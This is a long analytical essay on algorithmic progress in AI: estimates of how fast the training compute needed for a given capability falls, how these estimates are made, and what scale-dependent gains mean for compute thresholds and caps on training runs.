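Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic for anyone hoping to train on a few chips. Carlsmith's estimates assume that a computer has all the memory and internal bandwidth it can use. He mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a brain, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every step. A brain-like model that stored just one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take up 100 terabytes. At 80 gigabytes per H100, a developer would need 1,250 chips to hold it, even if far fewer could handle the arithmetic.

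A cluster of that size costs tens of millions of dollars and is much easier to find than ten chips in an office. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as a defence against distributed training, and such a limit would also catch this kind of model. But it would work here only if the algorithm needs a separate number for each synapse, and nobody knows whether it does. Llama 3.1 405B has about 1/250 as many parameters as the brain has synapses, yet it stores more facts than any person knows.

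Uncertainty about the brain's speed is the weakest point in the case. If the true figure is 10^17 FLOP/s, a perfect imitation of human learning would reach California's threshold, and an imperfect one would exceed it. The risk remains because the lower half of the range would put a perfect imitation below the threshold. If Carlsmith's probabilities are roughly right, a learning method that needs far less compute is physically plausible, but the most extreme version, superintelligence from a single consumer graphics card, is much less so.

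### From possible to discovered

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. The brain's example likewise doesn't show how soon people could build AI that matches it. Carlsmith himself says that even if his best guesses are right, it doesn't follow that AI as capable as the brain will arrive soon, because creating the software may be very hard.

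Byrnes guesses, without claiming much confidence, that the new method will take 5 to 25 years. He compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. Its proof might turn out to be short. That is a fair answer to the objection that a simple algorithm would have been found by now, but it gives no reason to expect the discovery in this decade rather than the next century. Neuroscientists have worked on the cortex for decades and still disagree about what its layers do.

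He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in very profitable technologies. His counterexamples include Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. These are weak comparisons, since nobody was spending billions of dollars on improving suitcases. Companies and universities are spending that much on AI, which makes a long-overlooked method less likely, though much of the effort goes into improving language models rather than replacing them.

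Cheap computing is the best reason to expect a discovery sooner. Almost no one could afford a run of 10^24 FLOP a decade ago, but a well-funded university group can now, so many more people can test ideas at the scale of a human lifetime. Epoch AI notes that many of the algorithms behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough compute to run them. The same could be true today of a published but neglected idea. Cold Takes, a blog that examined Cotra's forecast, argues that as compute becomes plentiful, other obstacles will become the bottlenecks, and people will have strong incentives and several decades to remove them.

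The record since 2020 favours gradual progress. Yudkowsky had criticised Cotra's forecast partly because he expected a new paradigm to make her calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that no such paradigm had arrived. Scaling laws had mostly held, and the forecast had put AI too late chiefly because ordinary efficiency gains came faster than Cotra assumed. The retrospective also notes that Yudkowsky had offered two routes to an earlier date, a new paradigm or quick success for existing methods, and that the second came about. Six years without a new paradigm is modest evidence against one arriving in any given year, but it is little evidence against Byrnes's view, because his earliest date is about 2030.

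### Whether there would be a warning

A better method would do less damage to oversight if the largest developers adopted it quickly and used it in runs that regulators could see. That has been the pattern so far. When reasoning training began to work in 2024, leading companies put more compute into it. Barnett places reasoning models partway between ordinary algorithmic progress and a real paradigm change, and he calls a paradigm that needs dramatically less compute the more speculative danger. If such a paradigm followed the same pattern, governments would probably see powerful systems at large companies before small groups had them, as with the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe.

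Byrnes expects this pattern to fail because of how a brain-like system would learn. Language models learn by imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities well before they match people overall, so companies invested in them early. A brain-like learner would have to work everything out from experience, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games without human examples. Until it was nearly as good as people, it would look worse than existing language models, and few investors would care. Byrnes thinks it would then soon surpass people, after 0 to 30 person-years of further research and at most about two years. He does not rule out this happening within a single training run.

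Game-playing programs went from weak to superhuman without stopping at the human level, which supports one half of this argument, but they needed far more practice than people do, which weakens the other half. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program described earlier, trained on 4.9 million games against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. A system that learned about the whole world from scratch this way might need a great deal of compute, which would make its developer easier to detect.

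He also estimates two years or less partly because he cannot think of an obstacle that would delay a promising system for longer. That is weak support for a claim about an algorithm nobody has seen. Language-model developers have met many obstacles that became clear only at scale. A learner that improves through experience would probably learn badly for a while before it learned well, and the people working on it would see that happen even if regulators did not.

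The two accounts lead to different ideas about whom to watch. Barnett argues that the number of researchers able to advance the frontier is still fairly small, so governments that wanted to restrict research could track them and interview them about their work. Byrnes expects the discovery to come from people outside that group, who experiment with toy models and publish the results openly. He thinks any attempt to regulate that work is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

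## Estimates of algorithmic progress from the record of published models

No one can predict when a discovery will come, but researchers can measure how quickly compute needs have fallen so far. They compare the release dates, training compute and test scores of published models. Their estimates of the yearly fall range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold. In the earlier example, a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and becomes untraceable at 10^22. Reaching that point would take about 17 years if compute needs fell 1.7-fold a year, and a little over two years if they fell 60-fold a year.

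### Fitting a rate

The most direct method starts by fixing a level of performance, such as a score of 80 per cent on a test. The researcher lists every model that reached the level, in order of release, and keeps only those that took less compute than all the earlier ones. A straight line through the logarithm of their compute against time then gives the rate. Suppose the cheapest model at that level took 10^25 FLOP in January 2023, 3 × 10^24 a year later and 10^24 a year after that. The line falls by half a power of ten each year, so

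yearly fall = 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2-fold

halving time = 12 months × log 2 / log 3.2 ≈ 7 months

The alternative is a regression, which uses every model in the dataset, including those that set no record. The researcher assumes an equation relating performance to compute and release date, and fits its constants to the data. If a year of progress raises scores as much as tripling compute does, the compute needed to reach a given score is falling by a factor of three each year. The estimate is reliable only if the assumed equation is accurate.

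### Image classifiers

An early estimate from OpenAI, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), measured how little compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Mostly by training open-source versions of those designs, Hernandez and Brown counted the operations each one used in training before the right label was among its top five guesses for 79.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could do this with 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and half as many operations per pass. Over seven years, that is a 1.7-fold fall each year, or a halving about every 16 months.

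The study counted operations because dollar costs combine several trends. The number of operations needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger classifier, had fallen tenfold. In a public competition, the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in under a year, partly because of cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips. Compute thresholds count FLOP, so the tenfold figure is the relevant one for them.

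AlexNet came within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If training had stopped there, the gain in the OpenAI estimate would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, but the yearly rate would hardly have changed, at a factor of 1.6. The choice of performance level matters more. An old design can reach an easy level with a little more compute, which makes algorithms look unimportant. It might need an enormous amount to reach a hard level, so almost all the improvement looks algorithmic. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), choosing an easy or a hard level could change the OpenAI estimate by about a factor of ten.

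To avoid picking a single accuracy level, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a regression to more than a hundred published ImageNet classifiers. In their equation, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, and both can grow with the release date as methods improve. One year of progress added 0.159 to the effective-compute term, and multiplying physical compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.154. A year of progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. Their headline estimate is slightly slower, with the compute needed for a given accuracy halving every nine months, or falling 2.5-fold a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a rate between 8-fold and 1.4-fold a year.

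### Language models up to 2023

The most cited estimate for language models comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They analysed hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, close to a threefold reduction a year. Ho reviewed this study and its successors in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Using updated data, he gives the threefold estimate a 95 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

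The most serious criticism is that the 2024 regression ignored differences between developers. It assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others, and those may also be the ones that train the largest models, so the regression can't separate a developer's skill from its compute. Parker Whitfill, an economist of AI progress, argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction and that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study found. Ho calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Yet Whitfill's own 2025 estimate with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker was also threefold a year, with an interval of 2-fold to 40-fold.

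*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that two other figures are close to threefold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold. An MIT group estimated about threefold from the prices companies charge for using open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the MIT figure is based on the price of running models rather than the compute used to train them.

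The 2024 study also covers only pre-training. Since 2023, developers have relied much more on later stages of training, including reasoning training, so the study's rate probably understates how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling now.

### Estimates since 2023

Researchers who want to include recent models have to compare them on benchmarks, and benchmarks wear out. Within a year or two the best models score close to 100 per cent, and no single test covers both GPT-4 and its successors well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

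score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent, and α sets how steeply it rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The constants come from a fit to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The next step separates compute from methods:

C = k × log F + b

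F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that Meta trained in much the same way at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

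e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Using only the first Llama generation gives a 5-fold yearly fall, while Llama 2 gives 4-fold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Extra compute seemed to add less capability in the Llama 3.1 family, so the equation attributes more of the general improvement to better recipes. Ho and colleagues don't know why that family differs. Their full range is from about 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Other reasonable choices also change the central estimate. Estimating k from every model with known compute gives 2.7-fold, and a plain regression on compute and date gives 20-fold.

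Ho and colleagues checked their main estimate with the line-fitting method. They sorted models into ten overlapping groups of similar capability and measured how fast the lowest compute in each group fell. The median was a tenfold fall per year. The two groups with 12 models each give 5-fold and 10-fold. But models with capabilities between 0.9 and 1.2 give 3-fold, while those between 1.2 and 1.5 give 400-fold. Compute needs can hardly have fallen more than a hundred times faster at one level than at the next one up, so much of that difference must be noise. Ho and colleagues put these results in an appendix because they trust them less than the main estimate.

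They give an example of how the method can go wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month for a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. Compute needs plainly didn't fall that fast. The two companies were working at the same time with different methods, and xAI's needed far more compute. Any trend line drawn through models from different developers mixes such differences with progress over time, and the distortion is worse over shorter periods.

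MIRI used the line-fitting method as its main approach and got much higher figures. In its estimate, published the same month, it took training compute from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. It fitted a line for each capability level, set at every five points on the index, using models from March 2023 to September 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights MIRI chose by judgement, was 57-fold a year, which it rounded to 60.

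The average is 57 and the median 16 largely because of one level. At 45 points on the index, compute needs appear to fall 30,000-fold a year. The line for that level starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute. Without the 45-point level, the weighted average is about 25-fold. A critic suggested that the high figures came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models whose developers are widely thought to have made up for weak methods with a great deal of compute. When MIRI removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. The median is therefore the more reliable figure, and MIRI's overall guess, 20-fold with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200, is closer to it than to the average.

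MIRI also compared two models from one developer, Alibaba, which removes most of the difference between companies. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher on the index and took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an elevenfold drop that equates to more than 40-fold a year. Some of this saving was offset in use, because the newer model reasons at length before it answers and produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one.

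Of the models known in September 2025 to score at least 65 on the index, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used the least training compute, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's estimate came with a forecast that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach that score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, one twentieth as much. The critic, who thought the method unreliable, predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. The two forecasts differ by less than a factor of two, although MIRI and the critic disagreed about the evidence. A fair check has to use the 2025 version of the index, since MIRI expected its mix of tests to change.

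In his 2026 review, Ho gave a best guess of 10-fold a year for all training compute, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold, and said his guess might change from day to day. One of his comparisons is relatively clean. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Comparing this result with the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's other models gives a rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

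| Source | Models covered | What it holds fixed | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold | Up to tenfold, depending on the accuracy chosen |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers from 2012 | Accuracy, by regression | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| 2024 language-model study | Language models, 2012–2023 | Text prediction | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
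| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | Capability, by regression | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Language models to 2025 | Combined benchmark scale | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct check | Language models to 2025 | Combined benchmark scale | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, median | Language models, 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 16-fold | Overall guess 20, range 2 to 200 |
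| MIRI, weighted average | Language models, 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 57-fold | As above |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All of the above evidence | All training compute | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

At Ho and colleagues' best guess, the fall from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP would take four years, with a range of two and a half to thirteen. The lower estimates in the table use older data and leave out post-training, so they are probably too low for models since 2023. The agreement among the recent figures should count for somewhat less, because Ho and colleagues and MIRI both took their compute figures from Epoch AI.

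### Catching up and moving the frontier

Barnett reports that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, but the two figures measure different things. MIRI's 60-fold figure is a catch-up rate, meaning how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. Researchers can measure this from released models if they have decent compute figures.

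The frontier rate is the yearly improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. Measuring it requires comparing a new method with an old one at the same enormous amount of compute, which nobody has done. Hernandez and Brown lacked this comparison when they estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in physical compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, but that gain came from models that matched AlexNet's performance. Nobody had trained AlexNet's design with 2018 amounts of compute, so no one knows whether modern methods were 25 times more efficient at that scale.

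There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the capability is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. It can also train on a stronger model's outputs. Ho mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its parent model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. But the frontier rate could be higher if returns to compute diminish at the largest scales, because matching the gain from a better method would then take an enormous amount of extra compute. MIRI is unsure how strongly returns diminish on practical tasks.

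Ho and colleagues come closer to measuring the rate of progress at the frontier, because their main estimate follows the most capable model at each date and excludes distilled models. When they instead follow the models with the best recipes, regardless of size, their central estimate rises from 6-fold to 9-fold. They also estimate that better recipes alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year at fixed compute, compared with 0.55 units a year for the frontier as a whole.

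The catch-up rate matters most for a compute threshold, because it determines how soon developers below the threshold can reproduce what the largest models do. It may be misleading for a cap, because if the cap stops everyone from training a large model with some dangerous ability, followers have no such model to copy or distil and no demonstration that it can be done. Even so, at the rate Ho and colleagues found for better recipes, the best models under a cap could keep improving at roughly half their recent speed if methods kept improving without ever larger experiments.

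### Other reasons the numbers differ

Studies measure progress with different tests, and the choice of test affects the estimate. Text-prediction tests reward a model for retaining anything in its training data, useful or not. Beren Millidge notes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Meta's old Llama 2 probably beats Alibaba's much newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark tests. Benchmarks instead measure the skills that developers now work on. The Artificial Analysis index, for example, includes tasks that require using software tools. Hardly any developer trained models for such tasks two years earlier, so the old models look worse and progress looks faster.

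Developers may also tune models to the tests, and test questions can leak into training data. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing capability estimates from benchmarks that the leading companies publicise with estimates from benchmarks that they don't. Models did slightly better on the publicised ones, by 0.12 units, or two or three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result is mildly reassuring about deliberate tuning, but the comparison would miss any leak that affected both groups of benchmarks.

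Better data accounts for an unknown share of the measured gains, and Millidge thinks it accounts for most of them. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered, rewritten and machine-generated text aimed at the tasks they care about. Two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each earn around $1 billion a year, largely from AI laboratories. Ho agrees that data probably explains a lot. GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Its design is not different enough to explain a gain that large.

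How much data contributes is still hard to say. Ho and his co-authors tried to divide the gains in language models between data and model size, but small changes to the fitting procedure reversed the answer. Erdil and Besiroglu found that almost none of the progress in image classification came from using data more efficiently, though their claim is narrower than Millidge's because they counted the number of pictures and not their quality. For compute thresholds, it matters little why a skill comes to need less compute, but the cause matters a good deal for predicting which skills will. Data aimed at mathematics or coding may reduce the compute needed for good scores in those subjects by far more than it reduces the compute needed to guide someone through work in a biology laboratory. None of these rates measures a dangerous capability directly.

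Most large developers don't publish their models' training compute, so Epoch AI often has to estimate it from clues such as hardware, parameter counts and dataset size. Line-fitting uses the models with the lowest estimated compute at each capability level, and these are often models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of MIRI's analysis gave an estimate of 200-fold progress a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong figures for two small models. Even without such mistakes, a larger dataset is more likely to include an underestimate, so the lowest estimate can fall as models are added over time, without any algorithmic progress.

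Missing models also cause errors. In MIRI's data, GPT-4 is the first model to reach the levels of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models from before 2023 have no usable figures. Reaching a level of 5 would have taken much less compute than GPT-4 used, so the starting compute is too high and its fall looks too steep. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it was left out because it has no good compute estimate.

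The studies also count mainly pre-training compute. MIRI believes that later training added less than 10 per cent for the great majority of its models, though not for Grok 4. The studies leave out compute spent on answering questions, and price estimates show how much this can matter. MIRI found that the price per million tokens at a given index score fell about 82-fold a year, while the MIT price study, which allowed for how many tokens each model used, found a fall of only 5-fold to 10-fold.

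### What past rates leave open

All of these rates are averages, which can hide sudden jumps. A steady threefold fall each year for eleven years amounts to about 177,000-fold, and a twofold yearly fall with a single 86-fold jump comes to about the same total. A jump that large should be visible in data on hundreds of models, but with only five or six models at each level, as in most of MIRI's lines, it might look like a steep slope.

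The improvements visible in the record so far are much smaller. Among the models that successively matched AlexNet with less compute, the largest single improvement was 4.3-fold, from AlexNet to GoogleNet in 2014. The clearest recent improvement came from reasoning training. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models were roughly ten times as efficient on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on a mathematics benchmark. A forecast that Ho and colleagues fitted to data up to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of these models, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Using a statistical test, they date a change in the trend to spring 2024, a few months before that release, after which frontier capability grew almost twice as fast. However, the test also detects a change in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contain none, so both the date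 and the size of the change are doubtful.

No hundredfold jump appears in the data from 2012 to 2025, but 13 years is a short record for an event that might be rare. If such a jump were equally likely each year, the record would rule out only chances above about 20 per cent a year, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A chance of 5 per cent a year would be compatible with the record and would make a jump more likely than not within 14 years.

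Older fields of computing offer a longer record. Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six areas, including chess programs and factoring, found that improvement was mostly incremental and fairly smooth over several years. Software for mixed-integer programming, which businesses use for scheduling and planning, doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. Hernandez and Brown, who report that figure, note that it is an average over 1,892 problems, which smooths out jumps on any single problem. They also note that the head of a company selling such software designed the test. Progress varied much more in a survey of 57 textbooks and over 1,100 papers. About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, and most of the rest had improved as fast as hardware or faster. This record makes smooth progress the sensible default, but these fields had no equivalent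 of the brain to suggest that a method needing much less compute exists.

A new method would also enter these datasets late, because it appears only after someone has trained a model with it, released the model, tested it on shared benchmarks and disclosed enough to estimate its compute. In simulations by Ho and colleagues where the data were moderately noisy and all the models sped up, their method detected a doubling in the pace of capability growth two or three months after it began. If a small group kept its model private, the datasets would not include it.

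The equation that Ho and colleagues use also assumes that a better recipe saves the same factor of compute in a small run as in a large one, because k stays fixed. They suspect that this may be wrong and that the compute needed could be falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too few models at different scales to test it. The MIT experiments mentioned earlier, which found larger gains in larger runs, support that suspicion. The 2024 study implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for less than 100-fold of it in small training runs.

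## What retraining experiments show about small and large runs

Released models differ in too many ways to show whether a better method saves as much compute in a small run as in a large one. A retraining experiment can test this. A researcher trains the same model with and without one innovation and compares how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss:

compute-equivalent gain = FLOP needed without the innovation / FLOP needed with it

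Suppose a model needs 3 × 10^16 FLOP without the innovation and 2 × 10^16 with it, a gain of 1.5. The researcher then repeats the comparison with larger models. If the gain stays at 1.5, the innovation is scale-invariant and helps everyone equally. If the gain rises to 5 or 50, the innovation is scale-dependent and helps developers with large clusters most, so compute limits would lose effectiveness more slowly.

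### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 language-model study had credited to algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It had 3.6 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has over 100,000 times as many. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Then they measured the compute needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

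| Component | Modern version compared with older one | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps signals between layers in a stable range | Before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of tokens | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, which shapes each neuron's output | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
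| Learning-rate schedule | Three common schedules compared | Under 1.05 |

These gains are smaller than the inventors of each technique reported, but multiplying them together still overstates their combined effect. The gains for every component in the table except the optimiser multiply to 3.55, but reverting all of those components at once made a difference of only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Replacing one modern component at a time with an older one therefore exaggerates how much each component matters.

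The retraining experiments also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, but the Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

Some innovations are hard to test on tiny models, so the team took estimates from other papers. The main such innovation is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network runs for each token. They put its gain at no more than twofold. Including these estimates still gave a total gain of less than 100-fold, leaving a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

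### How the advantage grows with compute

The explanation that Gundlach and colleagues favour is that a few innovations give much larger gains in larger runs. They trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached for a given amount of compute C:

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)  
LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. To find its advantage at a given size, set the two losses equal and solve for the compute that the LSTM would need:

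LSTM compute / Transformer compute = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 9.4 × 10^−6 × C^0.39

where C is now the Transformer's compute. A small difference between exponents becomes an enormous difference in compute:

| Transformer's training compute | Time on one H100 | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 2.5 seconds | about 6 times as much |
| 10^17 FLOP | 4 minutes | about 40 times |
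| 10^19 FLOP | 7 hours | about 220 times |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1 month | about 1,300 times |
| 10^23 FLOP | 8 years | about 8,000 times |

Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about six. Only the first two rows are close to what the team measured, because their largest Transformer took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train.

The other scale-dependent innovation was a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of it into the model, so that a run with ten times the compute would have about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. Two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. The 2020 advice had come from runs too small to reveal this. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute the change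 saves, which gives only a 1.2-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, but a 7-fold gain at 10^23 and a 46-fold gain at 10^25.

The first version of their paper extended these results to the compute of leading models in 2023 and estimated a 6,930-fold total gain. The two scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else a factor of about 2.6. A revised version cuts the total to 3,360. That is still far more than 100, but about 6.5 times less than the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. The researchers suggest that better data and many small innovations could make up the difference.

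The total depends heavily on the gap between the two exponents. When the team widened or narrowed that gap by a quarter, keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. In every case the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of it. The LSTM's curve is also less reliable than the Transformer's, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly, but nobody is likely to train one at 10^23 FLOP to find out.

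### What a small developer gains

If the extrapolation is roughly right, rates taken from the largest models overstate the gains of people with very little compute. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates the gap in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers who kept up with the growth in compute, but only 155-fold for anyone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months for the first group and every 13 for the second. If the 155-fold gain is spread over 2012 to 2023 instead, it equals a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the fall from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP would take 20 years, compared with 8.4 at the threefold rate.

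Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than its advocates assumed. Some of them also want to ban research on algorithms, partly because they expect compute needs to keep falling threefold a year. A slower fall under a cap would make that ban less necessary. Forethought is more sceptical of plans to let training runs keep growing while governments hold back algorithmic progress. In a very large run, even a badly built Transformer easily beats an LSTM, so larger runs would make good ideas easy to spot.

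This reassurance depends on what counts as small. One H100 can do 10^18 FLOP in 42 minutes, and no proposal would limit people to so little compute. The clusters that inspectors are likely to miss have perhaps eight chips, which can do 10^23 FLOP in a year. On the fitted curves, the Transformer gives a developer with that much compute an 8,000-fold advantage over an LSTM. That is a large gain, even though a developer with 8,000 chips gets an advantage about 15 times larger.

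Scale-dependent gains can even make a fixed limit fail faster. According to the same curves, a Transformer needs only about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than two years' work for one H100, to match the loss an LSTM would reach with 10^26. If a government had based its limit on what LSTMs could do, a single invention would have cut the compute needed for that capability more than 4,000-fold. Few developers could have used a run of that size in 2017, so the gain arrived gradually as budgets grew. A similar invention could take effect much sooner today because far more people have enough compute to benefit from it. The extrapolation is long, and a loss is not a dangerous capability, but the example shows that a scale-dependent method can still be very useful on a few chips. Scale dependence would protect a compute limit only if the gains began above the limit.

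The experiments are more reassuring about progress since the Transformer. At 10^22 FLOP, the later components together give a gain of 1.33, the mixture-of-experts design about 2, and the change in data about 3.4. Combined, that is roughly a ninefold gain in eight years, or a factor of 1.3 a year. The mixture-of-experts figure may be too low, since Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20, both growing with scale. Using 7 instead of 2 raises the yearly rate to about 1.5. Benchmark-based estimates for recent models are far higher, with central values of 6-fold to 20-fold. If both kinds of estimate are sound, most of the recent progress comes from what these experiments left out, mainly better data and training after pre-training.

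Nobody has measured how those depend on scale. Forethought suspects that reasoning training works badly in small models, because it reinforces successful attempts and a weak model makes too few of them. Data filtering may instead help small runs more. One paper Forethought cites found that filtering helps at low compute but becomes harmful when compute is high enough. If so, better data would help developers with small clusters more than it helps the largest companies.

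### Gains that need compute and gains that don't

The University of Chicago group mentioned earlier reached similar conclusions using a different method. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known innovations into two classes. Compute-independent advances help about equally at every size, while compute-dependent ones do little for small runs, or even harm them, but improve large ones. The group classified most innovations by reading the original papers, then tested several by training small language models of two sizes.

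Their largest case is again the Transformer. In the 2017 paper that introduced it, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP translated as well as an earlier model trained with 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, a gain of about 23 times. A larger Transformer matched a system that had used 52 times as much compute, but that system was an ensemble of several separately trained models, so the ratio overstates the Transformer's gain. The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of about 140 times for the smaller Transformer. The translation comparison involves a different task and different predecessors, but it gives reason to suspect that the curves are too steep.

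In their own tests, Sanderson and colleagues got a combined gain of 3.5 from three compute-independent advances: layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer on a GPU. FlashAttention shortens training without reducing the number of operations, so part of that gain may not lower a training run's FLOP count. The compute-dependent techniques made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline in the larger one. This is consistent with classifying them as compute-dependent, but the team never trained a model large enough to see the gains they expected.

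These results can support opposite messages about chip restrictions. In the paper, the group emphasises that restricting hardware cannot stop all progress, because compute-independent advances continue. Henry Josephson, one of its members, emphasised the other side in an essay for Epoch AI, estimating that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain, so developers with little compute miss most of it and export controls slow them down. But he warned that thresholds become harder to set, since some capability gains will appear below any level a regulator chooses.

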